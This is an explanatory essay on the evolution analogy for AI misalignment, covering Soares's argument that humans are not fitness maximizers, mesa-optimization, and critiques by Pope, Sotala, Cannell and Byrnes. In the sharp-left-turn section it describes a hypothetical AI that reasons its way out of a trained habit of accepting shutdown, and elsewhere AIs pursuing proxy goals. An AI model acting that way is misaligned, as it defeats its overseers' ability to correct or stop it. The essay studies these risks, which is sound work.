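# "Humans aren't fitness maximizers": Nate Soares and the evolution analogy for AI misalignment

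## What Soares argued in 2022

The evolution analogy is an argument about AI that starts from an observation about people. Natural selection has always favoured whatever spreads genes, yet it produced a species that invents contraception and listens to music. If such strong selection for one thing produced minds that pursue other things, then training an AI to score well on some measure may also produce an AI that pursues something its makers never intended. Nate Soares defended the premise about people in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 4 October 2022 under his username, So8res. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that people kept disputing the premise when he raised it, and that he suspected they were conflating several claims.

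Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), which measures how well an organism spreads its genes. It counts the organism's own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of your genes in the relevant sense, and a sister's child carries a quarter. So an act that leaves you with one fewer child raises your IGF if it gives your sister three more, but lowers it if it gives her only one more.

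A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers choose a score, the training objective, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text. Gradient descent then repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that slightly improves the score. No step writes a goal into the network. Inner misalignment occurs when the trained system pursues a goal other than its training objective. People may not notice as long as both goals lead to the same actions. The difference becomes visible after a distribution shift, when the system meets situations unlike those it was trained in.

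### The analogy before Soares

Soares inherited the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who set out the part about humans in two blog posts in November 2007. Neither post mentions AI. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides to argue that organisms act on evolved drives that once promoted fitness, without aiming at fitness itself. Yudkowsky uses taste buds as his example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. People still like them now that they are no longer scarce, so they eat chocolate, get fat and find fewer partners. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone deliberately trying to maximize IGF would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

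Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection had not produced creatures that want IGF and reason out the rest. Such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that food leads to offspring, and it would give up sweets once they stopped helping. But no human had the concept of IGF before the twentieth century, and animals were learning from rewards long before any of them could plan. An ancestral brain could learn that apples taste good, but it could not work out that sugar in autumn means body fat in winter and a mate in spring. When hominids did begin to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had, which took a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding its motives from scratch. Selection for one criterion had produced "a thousand shards of desire", and Yudkowsky was glad of it.

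The analogy took on a technical form in the next decade. *Optimization daemons*, an entry on the explainer website Arbital, used "daemon" for an optimizer that arises from another optimization process, and counted humans as daemons of natural selection. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, rejected the word as too anthropomorphic and replaced it with "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. They describe training as two nested maximizations. The outer one picks the parameters θ whose behaviour π(θ) scores best on the training objective. In the inner one, the network picks the behaviour that scores best on its own objective. The network's objective does not enter the outer maximization, so training can produce a network with any internal objective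 that leads to high-scoring behaviour.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect substitutes of this kind. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes the child move its toe without any such reasoning. Pursuing a stand-in takes less computation than pursuing the real criterion, and in the ancestral environment it worked almost as well. In a footnote, though, they called evolution an "evocative analogy" and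 to some extent an existence proof, and said they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

Yudkowsky put much more weight on the evolution analogy in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 16 is that even hard training on an exact objective does not create an internal copy of that objective which the system keeps pursuing in new circumstances. His evidence is humans, "the only case we know about". Point 15 is that humans broke with inclusive genetic fitness long after they took up farming, when contraception and many other technologies arrived together, very quickly by the standards of natural selection. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in AI abilities to break many safety properties at once in the same way. He anticipated the objection that gradient descent is a different sort of process, and replied that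 it ignores the one observed case in which an outer process produced general intelligence. One case can show that such a failure is possible but not how often to expect it, and for that Yudkowsky relies on "deep theoretical reasons".

### Three claims and an assumption

This was the state of the argument when Soares tried to take it apart into pieces. He wanted people to stop treating three claims as one:

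- Humans do not literally optimize for IGF, and regularly trade it off against other things they value.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.
- Niceness is not "canonical": AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

Soares hoped the claim about humans was uncontroversial but defended it anyway. He gave some arguments for the claim about a poor future, while granting that it was more open to dispute. He also endorsed the claim about niceness but put off arguing for it.

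The analogy also depends on gradient descent resembling natural selection closely enough for the human case to be informative. Soares does not argue that it does, and his post never mentions gradient descent. Quintin Pope, who became the analogy's most persistent critic, criticized this gap in the comments.

### Would you take the trade?

Soares argues that people are not optimizers of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) mostly by describing offers that an IGF optimizer would accept. In one, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does by calculation, and with more foresight, what the enjoyment originally did, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that a person with no feeling for art would attract fewer partners, the offer includes an increase in your attractiveness that exactly cancels the loss. Soares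 then asks whether any objection you still have is a calculation about the number of your descendants and your relatives' descendants, or a defense of something you are attached to.

Most parents care enormously about their children. Soares also imagines those children moving from biological bodies to silicon and leaving their genomes behind. A parent who valued them for their genes would have to regard almost everything at stake as lost, and Soares expects that few parents would.

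In the starkest offer, you are killed on the spot and replaced by an entity that uses your atoms to optimize, as hard as physically possible, for the IGF of your particular genes. An IGF optimizer would find this about the best offer there could be. Soares says he would eagerly accept the same deal if the replacement optimized for his "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what a person would want if they knew more and had thought it through. He therefore objects to what the replacement would optimize for, rather than to dying and being replaced.

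Pasha Kamyshev, commenting on the post, said that he used to share Soares's intuitions but that marriage and a child had changed his mind. He would consider giving up visual enjoyment for ten extra children, given a painless delivery, the means to give them a good start, and no loss of his mental abilities. He does care that his children have genomes. He found the replacement offer too abstract to answer, but pointed out that soldiers die for the benefit of their families. Still, he would only "consider" a trade with much better terms than Soares's, while a person whose one goal was IGF would not need the better terms.

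Soares raises what he calls a reasonable counterargument, that no psychologically small change to a human would greatly increase that human's IGF, since selection should already have produced any such change. He doesn't dispute this, and replies only that in a "very basic and naive sense" living as a human is not what it feels like to live as a fitness optimizer. The reply is thin, but I think it is enough for his purpose, because a creature can be at a local peak of fitness without having fitness as its goal.

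Martin Randall objected to the method of asking people. He pointed out that, in the present culture, telling people you would give up beauty for more offspring doesn't help your reproductive prospects. A true IGF optimizer would therefore refuse the trade like everybody else, so asking proves little. The stipulation about attractiveness doesn't answer this objection, because it removes only the harm from the imaginary operation, while Randall is concerned with the harm from saying yes in a real conversation.

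Alex Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the question in private. Randall answered that a title about "humans" in general relies on people pooling what they find, and an IGF optimizer would report the same finding as everyone else. He added that, since people are imperfect liars, an IGF optimizer might do best to believe its own denial, so even its private answer would be no. He admitted that this prediction is weaker, because it depends on whether self-deception does the optimizer less harm than lying badly. Flint granted that people's behaviour could fit IGF optimization perfectly while they truly care about something else, but he held that a person can find the courage to look at their own nature despite the social pressure.

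Randall is right that testimony is weak evidence here, but his alternative posits a goal that people cannot find in themselves and that does not show in what they say or think. Only their behaviour, including birth rates, could settle whether they have it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system actually uses to choose its actions from the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour, and Soares needs a claim about the first. If people did have Randall's hidden goal, the analogy's premise would be false, because selection would have given them its own criterion as a goal.

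### If an AI valued goodness as people value fitness

Even if Soares is right about people, they still love their children, which seems close to IGF, so perhaps an AI that cared about friendship and art alongside some alien goals would be close enough too. Soares answers that the best outcome by a given standard is often an extreme one, and that similar standards diverge at the extremes. On the savanna, loving one's children and spreading one's genes involved much the same acts. If people could move their children into silicon, they would still love them, but the children would no longer carry their genes. A powerful enough AI might likewise satisfy its own version of goodness with something that people would find worthless.

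Soares considers the objection that evolution wants nothing, and that nobody can say whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of a genome. He agrees, but says this makes matters worse. People would not care what evolution wanted even if it did have a clear wish. An AI could likewise see its makers' wishes as too incoherent to count as goals, and not care about them anyway. The parallel is looser than he allows, because developers, unlike natural selection, can notice a mistake and change the training partway through.

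The alignment researcher Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, objected to this part. Soares had written that once an AI leaves training and "starts really optimizing", any mismatch between its ends and human values is likely to grow. Turner thought this argument would make even small differences in values count as serious misalignment. He imagined a copy of himself who also values coffee, at $40 a month, and who endorses that value on reflection. It is hard to believe that the two would be badly misaligned in any future where one of them starts really optimizing, since the copy would presumably run the world much as Turner would, with some more coffee in it.

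The example refutes the general claim that every small difference grows into a large one, but it is weaker against the claim about goodness and IGF. The copy has all of Turner's values plus a modest extra, while people, on Soares's account, never valued IGF itself, only stand-ins for it. An AI that valued stand-ins for goodness could go badly wrong where an AI that valued goodness and coffee would not, and Soares gives no way to tell in advance which one training will produce. Turner also objected to Soares's aside that human values are more complex than IGF and so harder to transmit. Humans did acquire human values, so at least one kind of learning system can form them readily. Soares did not reply in the thread.

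### Niceness

Soares also called it wishful thinking to hope that an AI would develop fairness and honesty under pressures similar to those that produced them in humans. On this view, an AI's mind has limited room, so it must pursue its goals through subgoals that may resemble human ones, and it will live among others who treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Soares gave his reasons for rejecting this view nine days later, in *Niceness is unnatural*.

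He concedes there that caring about others in a way they can verify is advantageous among humans, and that sociopathy has not taken over the species. But he argues that kindness is only one way to get those advantages. A reputation for honesty, or a mind that others can inspect, may work as well. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and which sorts of cheating people resent, and a different mind would have different ones. Empathy may depend on a quirk of human brains. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, imagining someone's pain can hurt. An AI built differently might never learn to feel anything similar. Finally, an AI that reflects on its own motives may not keep them. It might notice that it is nice only to people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to be nice to anyone.

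These are reasons to doubt that niceness would arise by default, but they are weaker against deliberate attempts to build it. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* agreed that a plan to rerun the ancestral pressures would fail but thought it unnecessary, because human kindness, whatever its origins, now operates through the design of human minds, which engineers could study directly. The commenter also thought that an AI that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid changes to itself that removed that value. A later reviewer noted that Soares had written "presumably" when saying that kindness helps people form alliances, and wanted experiments to determine whether agents can reliably develop niceness in a suitable environment.

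## Whether people maximize their fitness: biology and behaviour

### Family size and descendants

People's reports about their own motives are weak evidence, but researchers can also count descendants. A low birth rate does not by itself show that people fail to maximize IGF. Parents have limited time and food, so a couple with ten neglected children may have fewer grandchildren than a couple with four healthy ones. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that bred at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. The useful test is whether people who have smaller families have more descendants in later generations.

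Extra births sometimes brought diminishing returns. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* follows three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using registers that local clergymen kept by law. Among landless families, each further birth added less to a woman's fitness because fewer of her children survived to adulthood, but landowning families showed no such decline.

In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a modern city. They used a representative sample of 7,107 men living in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having a moderate number of children led to the most grandchildren. They found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Children from large families did get less schooling and earn less, so parents were trading the number of children against their education and income,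 but having fewer, better-off children did not lead to more grandchildren.

Counting only as far as grandchildren might miss a benefit of small families, since inherited wealth could lead to more descendants in later generations. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. According to LSHTM, the London school of public health whose researchers took part, the hypothesis was that small families produce richer children, who eventually have more children of their own. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that when parents had few children, the family's later members were better off socially and economically for as many as four generations, but there were fewer of them in the long run. These data can't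 rule out that inherited wealth might save a family line in some future famine, but they don't suggest that small families led to more descendants.

Birth rates have fallen since those Swedes were having children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves reproduction, have tended to assume that people in industrial societies do not maximize fitness. That assumption may partly explain why they long neglected such societies.

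Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argued that the decline began because wages came to depend more on education, fewer children died, and there were more things to buy, all of which gave people reasons to have fewer children and have them later. In their account, new technology then raised the return on schooling and paid work for women as well as men. They argued that people therefore have fewer children and more wealth than would maximize their fitness. Parents who evolved to keep investing in a child for as long as it helps will behave this way when another year of school nearly always helps.

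### Are people just bad at it?

In a post answering Soares, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that some people do optimize for IGF. She said these people pick partners for health and parenting ability, turn down careers that leave no room for a family, and judge every major decision by the number and quality of children it would allow. She thought they were a minority only because sex and status used to produce enough children without planning. She described herself as a "mediocre IGF optimizer" and expected humans to get better at it given "a constant environment and a few more generations".

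The family studies are evidence against this. People who tried to maximize their fitness but did it badly might have too many children or too few. Parents in Albuquerque and Sweden mostly err in one direction, towards smaller families and richer children, as one would expect if they valued their children's prospects for their own sake. Fitness maximizers could also err in one direction if their environment had changed and their rule of thumb about wealth was out of date. But they would want to hear about the Swedish result and would plan a larger family at once, which few parents would do.

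Commenters argued that people don't maximize their fitness by pointing to sperm banks, where a man can father many children at almost no cost but hardly any men go for that reason. Tekofsky had in mind people such as the fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on patients. One commenter replied that even these doctors fell far short of maximizing, because none he had read about had spent his savings on surrogate mothers, which they had the money to do and which takes no special skill. Another commenter suggested that a fairer test than success would be to tell a man who wants as many offspring as possible that donating sperm would work better than sleeping around, and see whether he gives up sex. If he does, he is a maximizer, even if he was slow to think of donating.

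Tekofsky had also described how pregnancy made her feel like part of an organism stretching across generations. A commenter replied that a fitness maximizer would not have needed pregnancy to change her feelings. She would already have cared about her cousins and their children in the same way, though less the more distantly they were related. A feeling that starts with pregnancy looks like an evolved drive to look after one's own child.

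Tekofsky accepted the criticism and marked her post as deprecated. She explained that she had used "optimizer" colloquially, to mean someone who makes some effort towards a goal, often through stand-ins for it. She had also thought Soares's side was claiming that training can never give a system the intended goal, and learned that this was not their point. Her forecast may still be partly right, since any heritable trait that leads to larger families should spread. But that trait would probably be a stronger wish for babies, or a readiness to join communities like the Amish that have many of them, rather than a wish for IGF.

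Tooby and Cosmides, whose work Yudkowsky drew on in 2007, had given a general reason to expect this. An animal cannot observe its fitness when it has to act, because the results arrive generations later. Acts that raise fitness also share no visible sign, since a good meal and a good mate have little in common. Someone who had to learn by trial and error that mating with a sibling is a mistake would find out only from the health of the children. Selection can produce an aversion instead, because lineages without one did worse over thousands of generations. Tooby and Cosmides therefore model people as adaptation-executers, whose behaviour should fit the conditions in which their drives evolved better than it fits the present.

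### What selection selects for

The argument so far rests on the premise that selection was "for" IGF. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, disputed this in 2023, arguing that selection targets traits and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

His example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a light variant and a dark one. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, 75% of those with one of each, and 50% of those with two dark copies. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

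| Gene copies | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The population started with 120 light copies (two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48) and 80 dark ones. The light variant's fitness is therefore 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the moths mate at random and the breeder follows the same rule, about 84% of the next generation will breed instead of 80%, so average fitness rises too.

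The breeder wanted light moths, however, not fit ones. The two fitness values measure how much the breeder favoured one colour over the other. Sotala pointed out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, so he thought it more informative to say that selection optimizes for a colour than for fitness. In nature, the favoured colour also changes. Soot from English factories gave dark peppered moths the better camouflage, and cleaner air later returned the advantage to light ones.

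Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. In an example Sotala took from a textbook, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The plants with trunks get more light and take over. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and each has put energy into wood that it could have put into fruit.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who wrote the most detailed reply, agreed with most of the biology but thought that the step from breeder to birds fails. The breeder could pick a colour at random and then arrange the breeding to produce it. In the wild, the environment comes first, and moths of a given colour spread because that colour helps them survive and reproduce. I think Gao is right about this. Predicting which colour will spread when the soot clears requires knowing which moths the birds will fail to spot, and this explains both the population's change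 to dark and its change back. The bushes do show that the thing being explained is a gene's success relative to its rivals, which can harm the population.

Sotala also argued, independently of how one describes selection, that people still want what they were selected to want, including sex, having children and protecting them. One 2022 survey he cited found that only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Even computer games appeal to old desires for company, stories and a feeling of competence.

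He also disputed the idea that contraception broke a previously reliable link between sex and children. Infants need years of care to survive, so sex alone never produced descendants. People have long limited their families, often by killing newborns or leaving them to die. David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, on which Sotala relied, reports that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have few children because they have to carry small ones from camp to camp, while farmers tend to have many because children can work. Sotala took up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that rich societies are gradually returning to forager habits. If so, the mechanism by which people weigh children against other desires is working as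 it always did.

One commenter answered that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the danger and physical strain of pregnancy. That is why birth rates fall when contraception arrives. Infanticide could also have served fitness, since a forager who cannot carry two infants may raise more surviving children by giving one up. The Swedish families, by contrast, limited their size and ended up with fewer descendants. The old motives may well be at work in both cases, but they no longer have the same result.

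### A weak and a strong form of the analogy

Gao thought that this was all the analogy needs. The claim is that old drives have new consequences, and he knew of no one who claimed that people had suddenly acquired new drives. He added that while the drive to blink specifies the behaviour, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify hardly anything about what to do. People have to work that out, and when circumstances change they may come up with something unprecedented. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people built laboratories and international organizations and eradicated smallpox, for motives that their ancestors also had.

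Sotala granted that behaviour can change this much but doubted that it shows a break in values. If people in antiquity were told about healers who destroyed a plague forever, they would understand why the healers did it and might honour them. If an AI carried its values into new situations in that way, its makers would generally be pleased.

The exchange led Sotala to separate two forms of the analogy. In the weak form, a drive keeps operating whether or not it still serves the purpose for which selection favoured it, so an AI trained to pursue something in one context may not pursue it in another. Sotala accepted this. In the strong form, the human case gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart unrecognizably from the intended goal. He rejected this and found the human case mildly reassuring, because people were selected to care about their offspring and mostly still do, despite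 many competing desires. An AI trained for only one thing, he thought, might keep pursuing it more reliably.

Gao replied that the weak form is the whole argument and sufficient. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the weak form is the claim that a departure can happen, with its size left open. Concluding that catastrophe will follow requires further claims about how powerful the AI will be and which stand-ins it will learn, and human family sizes cannot establish either. Another commenter argued that the reassuring reading also has a gap, because training for human values alone can still produce a stand-in for them, like the red objects in the maze example.

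### Counting the whole species

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) rejects the premise that something went wrong. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a predicted point at which an AI's abilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Cannell replied that human intelligence was such a leap in ability and that it went very well for human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1 by number of gene copies, humans score above 10,000. He thought it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because in many species only a small fraction ever reproduce, and selection works through such failures.

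He put this more formally in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue with a LessWrong user called TekhneMakre. B(W) is how well a state of the world W satisfies human brains, and E(W) is how well it scores on genetic fitness. For about 10,000 years, people have mostly steered the world toward higher B. E has still become very large, so any mismatch between the two has done little harm.

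Whether human fitness counts as large depends on the comparison. Cannell compared humans with other apes, while TekhneMakre compared them with what they could achieve if they tried to spread their genes. By the second standard, nearly everyone falls short, though TekhneMakre allowed a few exceptions, such as the most prolific sperm donors and perhaps Genghis Khan. Cannell cited Elon Musk as someone on course for high fitness without aiming at it. TekhneMakre replied by asking how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried.

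TekhneMakre also denied that selection favours a large total number of gene copies. Suppose gene A makes its carriers breed slightly more, but each copy makes the whole species breed slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. A will spread to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out, and B will disappear. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that genomes contain defences against genes that spread at their host's expense. Both are true, but species split and die out far less often than individuals breed, so selection between species has had much less opportunity to shape human minds.

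Cannell's best evidence is that nobody has found ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants. He argued that such ruins should exist if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing. But he conceded that a species that had died out this way would not be around to discuss it, and one commenter pointed out that the lack of ruins could mean that intelligence is rare.

The most direct reply to Cannell is that a population's success does not show what its members want. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and the power they gained led to more copies of human DNA. That power would have helped with almost any goal, so the growth in numbers is weak evidence of which goal people had. TekhneMakre looked instead at what people do once they have a choice, and found that many avoid having children and some hope to abandon DNA altogether. Cannell called this circular because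 it used a forecast as evidence. TekhneMakre answered that people have these intentions today, whether or not they are ever fulfilled. Cannell himself had written that "we'd hope" for some eventual decoupling from the goal of reproducing forever.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes made a related point about Cannell's score. The history of life so far fits a process that rewards only copies of physical DNA as well as it fits one that also rewards copies in accurate computer simulations. If people one day upload their minds, the future could score zero on the first measure and very high on the second. Past success therefore cannot show which measure people will keep satisfying.

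TekhneMakre conceded that selection does not plan or care about the future, so it has no goals with which people could be misaligned. He proposed calling people "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced a planner that pursues another. This term keeps the part of the analogy that concerns training and avoids Sotala's complaint about treating evolution as an agent.

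Cannell is also optimistic because he expects many AIs, whose differing errors will largely cancel out across the population, as he thinks human errors have. He compared a single AI suddenly taking over to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by IGF at 50% to 90%, and agreed that this left a high risk of disaster. Having many AIs would help only if their errors differed, since a fault they all picked up from the same kind of training would not cancel out.

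## How far natural selection resembles AI training

People's failure to pursue IGF is evidence about AI only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of AI doom at around 5%, thinks it does not.

### Two levels of learning

Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing which genomes are common. A genome specifies only how a brain will learn and what it will find rewarding. People then form their values over decades of learning, and what they learn does not pass into their genes. Pope calls this two-level optimization because an outer process selects learning systems, each of which then learns on its own.

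Gradient descent works directly on the network that acts. It changes the parameters that produced one output, and the changed parameters produce the next. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope matched up the parts of the two kinds of learner:

| Role | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
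| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Temporary values computed for each input |

In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to the learning a brain does during its lifetime. To imitate natural selection, a developer would have to write millions of training programs, run them all, delete every trained network, and keep the programs whose networks had performed best.

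A network trained by gradient descent could still search for ways to achieve a goal of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. Pope claims that we can learn almost nothing from the human case about how likely that is.

### A goal that selection could not reach

Pope's main argument about values, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022; AGI is artificial general intelligence), is that selection couldn't make ancestral humans value IGF because none of them had the concept. Selection can favour a trait only if it varies between individuals, and without the concept, nobody valued IGF more than anyone else did. In the comments on Soares's post, Pope compared instilling that value through selection to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept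 of human values while gradient descent is still shaping what it pursues.

Yudkowsky made the same observation about ancestral humans in 2007, but Pope uses it to argue that the failure had a specific cause that is absent from AI training.

James Payor, another commenter, doubted the history because he thought ancestral humans could keep track of how many descendants they had or how powerful their family was. He said he values some of these things himself. Pope replied that his account predicts this, since people tend to value things their ancestors could think about. He said none of those ideas would lead a man to donate as much sperm as he can. He added that an act's effects on IGF appear so late that a brain could hardly learn from them, even if its genes made raising IGF rewarding.

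Pope's argument explains the human case well, but it removes only one obstacle to aligning AI. People today can understand IGF without wanting it, and a network could likewise understand human values without pursuing them. Some human values may also be hard to identify. One commenter on Pope's post pointed out that many people value doing what is right, although philosophers still disagree about what that means.

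### Old systems and fresh ones

The evolution analogy usually treats the savanna as the training environment and the modern world as the place where the trained system is deployed. Pope objects that people alive today learned from modern surroundings, though they have roughly the same genes as their ancestors on the savanna. The analogy therefore compares two systems of the same design that learned from different data, while the worry about AI is that one trained system will behave differently in new situations. Two separately trained systems will usually differ more than one system does across two settings, so Pope thinks the human case makes AI look less predictable than it is.

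Pope's example is ice cream, which Yudkowsky had used to repeat his earlier point about taste buds. Pope answers that people come to like ice cream by eating it, because their brains reward them when they do. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He grants that this is hard, because developers often use a second trained network to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it will reward.

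Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found this no more reassuring. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) argued that if values depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing their data and methods should expect surprises. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else an AI's values could come from. Both points seem right. Developers have much more control over training than selection had over childhood, but they need to know what their choices will produce. Pope's distinction would also matter less for an AI that kept learning after its release, because it would form values in a new environment, as modern children do.

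### Direct is not the same as precise

Payor replied more broadly that gradient descent is no more sensitive than natural selection to how it gets results. A network has no separate part for values that training could adjust, so Payor expected gradient descent to build up a mess that later training would not clean up. As possible evidence, he mentioned that language models trained only to continue a text are hard to retrain to fill in a gap in the middle, though they learn this easily if they practise it from the start. Pope answered that his argument had only ever depended on gradient descent acting directly on the network, not on its being tidy.

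Gradient descent adjusts the network directly, but that doesn't determine which goal the network learns. In the maze with red doors, gradient descent can't distinguish between the two possible goals, so developers need data that does, such as mazes with blue doors.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, argues that natural selection depended only on which genes spread, and many different drives could have spread them. She says developers can rule out far more alternatives by giving a network billions of examples of what it should do. Her opponent, Doomimir, answers that selection can surprise people even when they choose the criterion. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that a breeder could have predicted this by thinking about which behaviour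 the criterion would favour. Doomimir's better point is that developers can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, so extra examples don't help with mistakes that nobody notices.

### Would a designer have done better?

Pope thought human learning within a lifetime was a better guide to AI than human evolution. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting a huge number of connections, and there are billions of people to study but only one case of human evolution. In 2022 he gave about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evidence from evolution, and the rest to other sources such as economics and machine learning. He later shifted much of the weight to results in machine learning.

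Pope's preferred comparison also has a gap between training and goals. Most people would not press a button that activated their brain's reward circuits as much as possible but killed someone in their family, even though those circuits helped to shape what they want. Pope calls this a form of inner misalignment, but he finds it less worrying than the gap between people's values and IGF, because people's values still resemble what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would not wipe them out after gaining enormous power.

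Steven Byrnes, who also prefers the comparison with human learning, showed how the worry could still apply without natural selection. He imagined a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high IGF. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that depends on hunger. She tests them on the savanna, makes some adjustments, and leaves them alone.

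Ev would be surprised that some of her humans care intensely about the position of Jupiter, that some satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors, and that some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. In Byrnes's version, Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime for training, and an adult for a finished AI. This version leaves out natural selection, so Pope's objection to two-level optimization doesn't apply to it.

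The story depends on Ev leaving, because a designer who stayed could have noticed the first sweet shop and changed the taste drive in the next generation. Byrnes thinks people will probably eventually let AIs act on their own and invent technologies without detailed human approval, and his comparison is strongest for such AIs.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), published four months before his post on fitness, Soares used human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend to situations far outside its training but its alignment does not. He expected some team to build an AI that begins to work well in such situations and eventually masters fields such as physics and bioengineering. It would probably need no special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

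Soares argued that an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations more easily than good goals. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so training on any of them pushes it towards general competence. He compared this to sliding into a well. But a competent thinker can have almost any goal, and nothing pulls its goal towards the one its makers wanted. He imagined developers who train an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and conclude that it will accept being shut down. Once the AI reasons better, it works out that staying in operation helps it get whatever it wants, and it abandons the trained habit.

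Soares did not mean that the AI would have to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains. One commenter objected that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI and human evolution, so the human example alone cannot show which methods will fail. Soares acknowledged that people can foresee problems and adjust an AI's training, which natural selection could not do. He also mentioned the objection that humans owe their power to culture, but chose not to argue the point.

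### Learning that outlives the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, centred his answer on culture. In most species, he argued, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes. Once humans began to pass on some of what they had learned, each generation could build on the last, so progress could speed up without a sudden improvement in their brains.

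He estimated the size of the change by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update in the same time. If only 1/10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, that is still equivalent to about 126,000 updates, which Pope rounds to a 100,000-fold speed-up.

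The calculation assumes that one update to a brain gathers at least as much useful information as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably gathers more, but he doesn't measure this. The share that culture keeps, one part in 10,000, is a guess, but even a large overestimate wouldn't change the conclusion much. If culture kept only one part in ten million, it would still move more than 100 times faster than genes.

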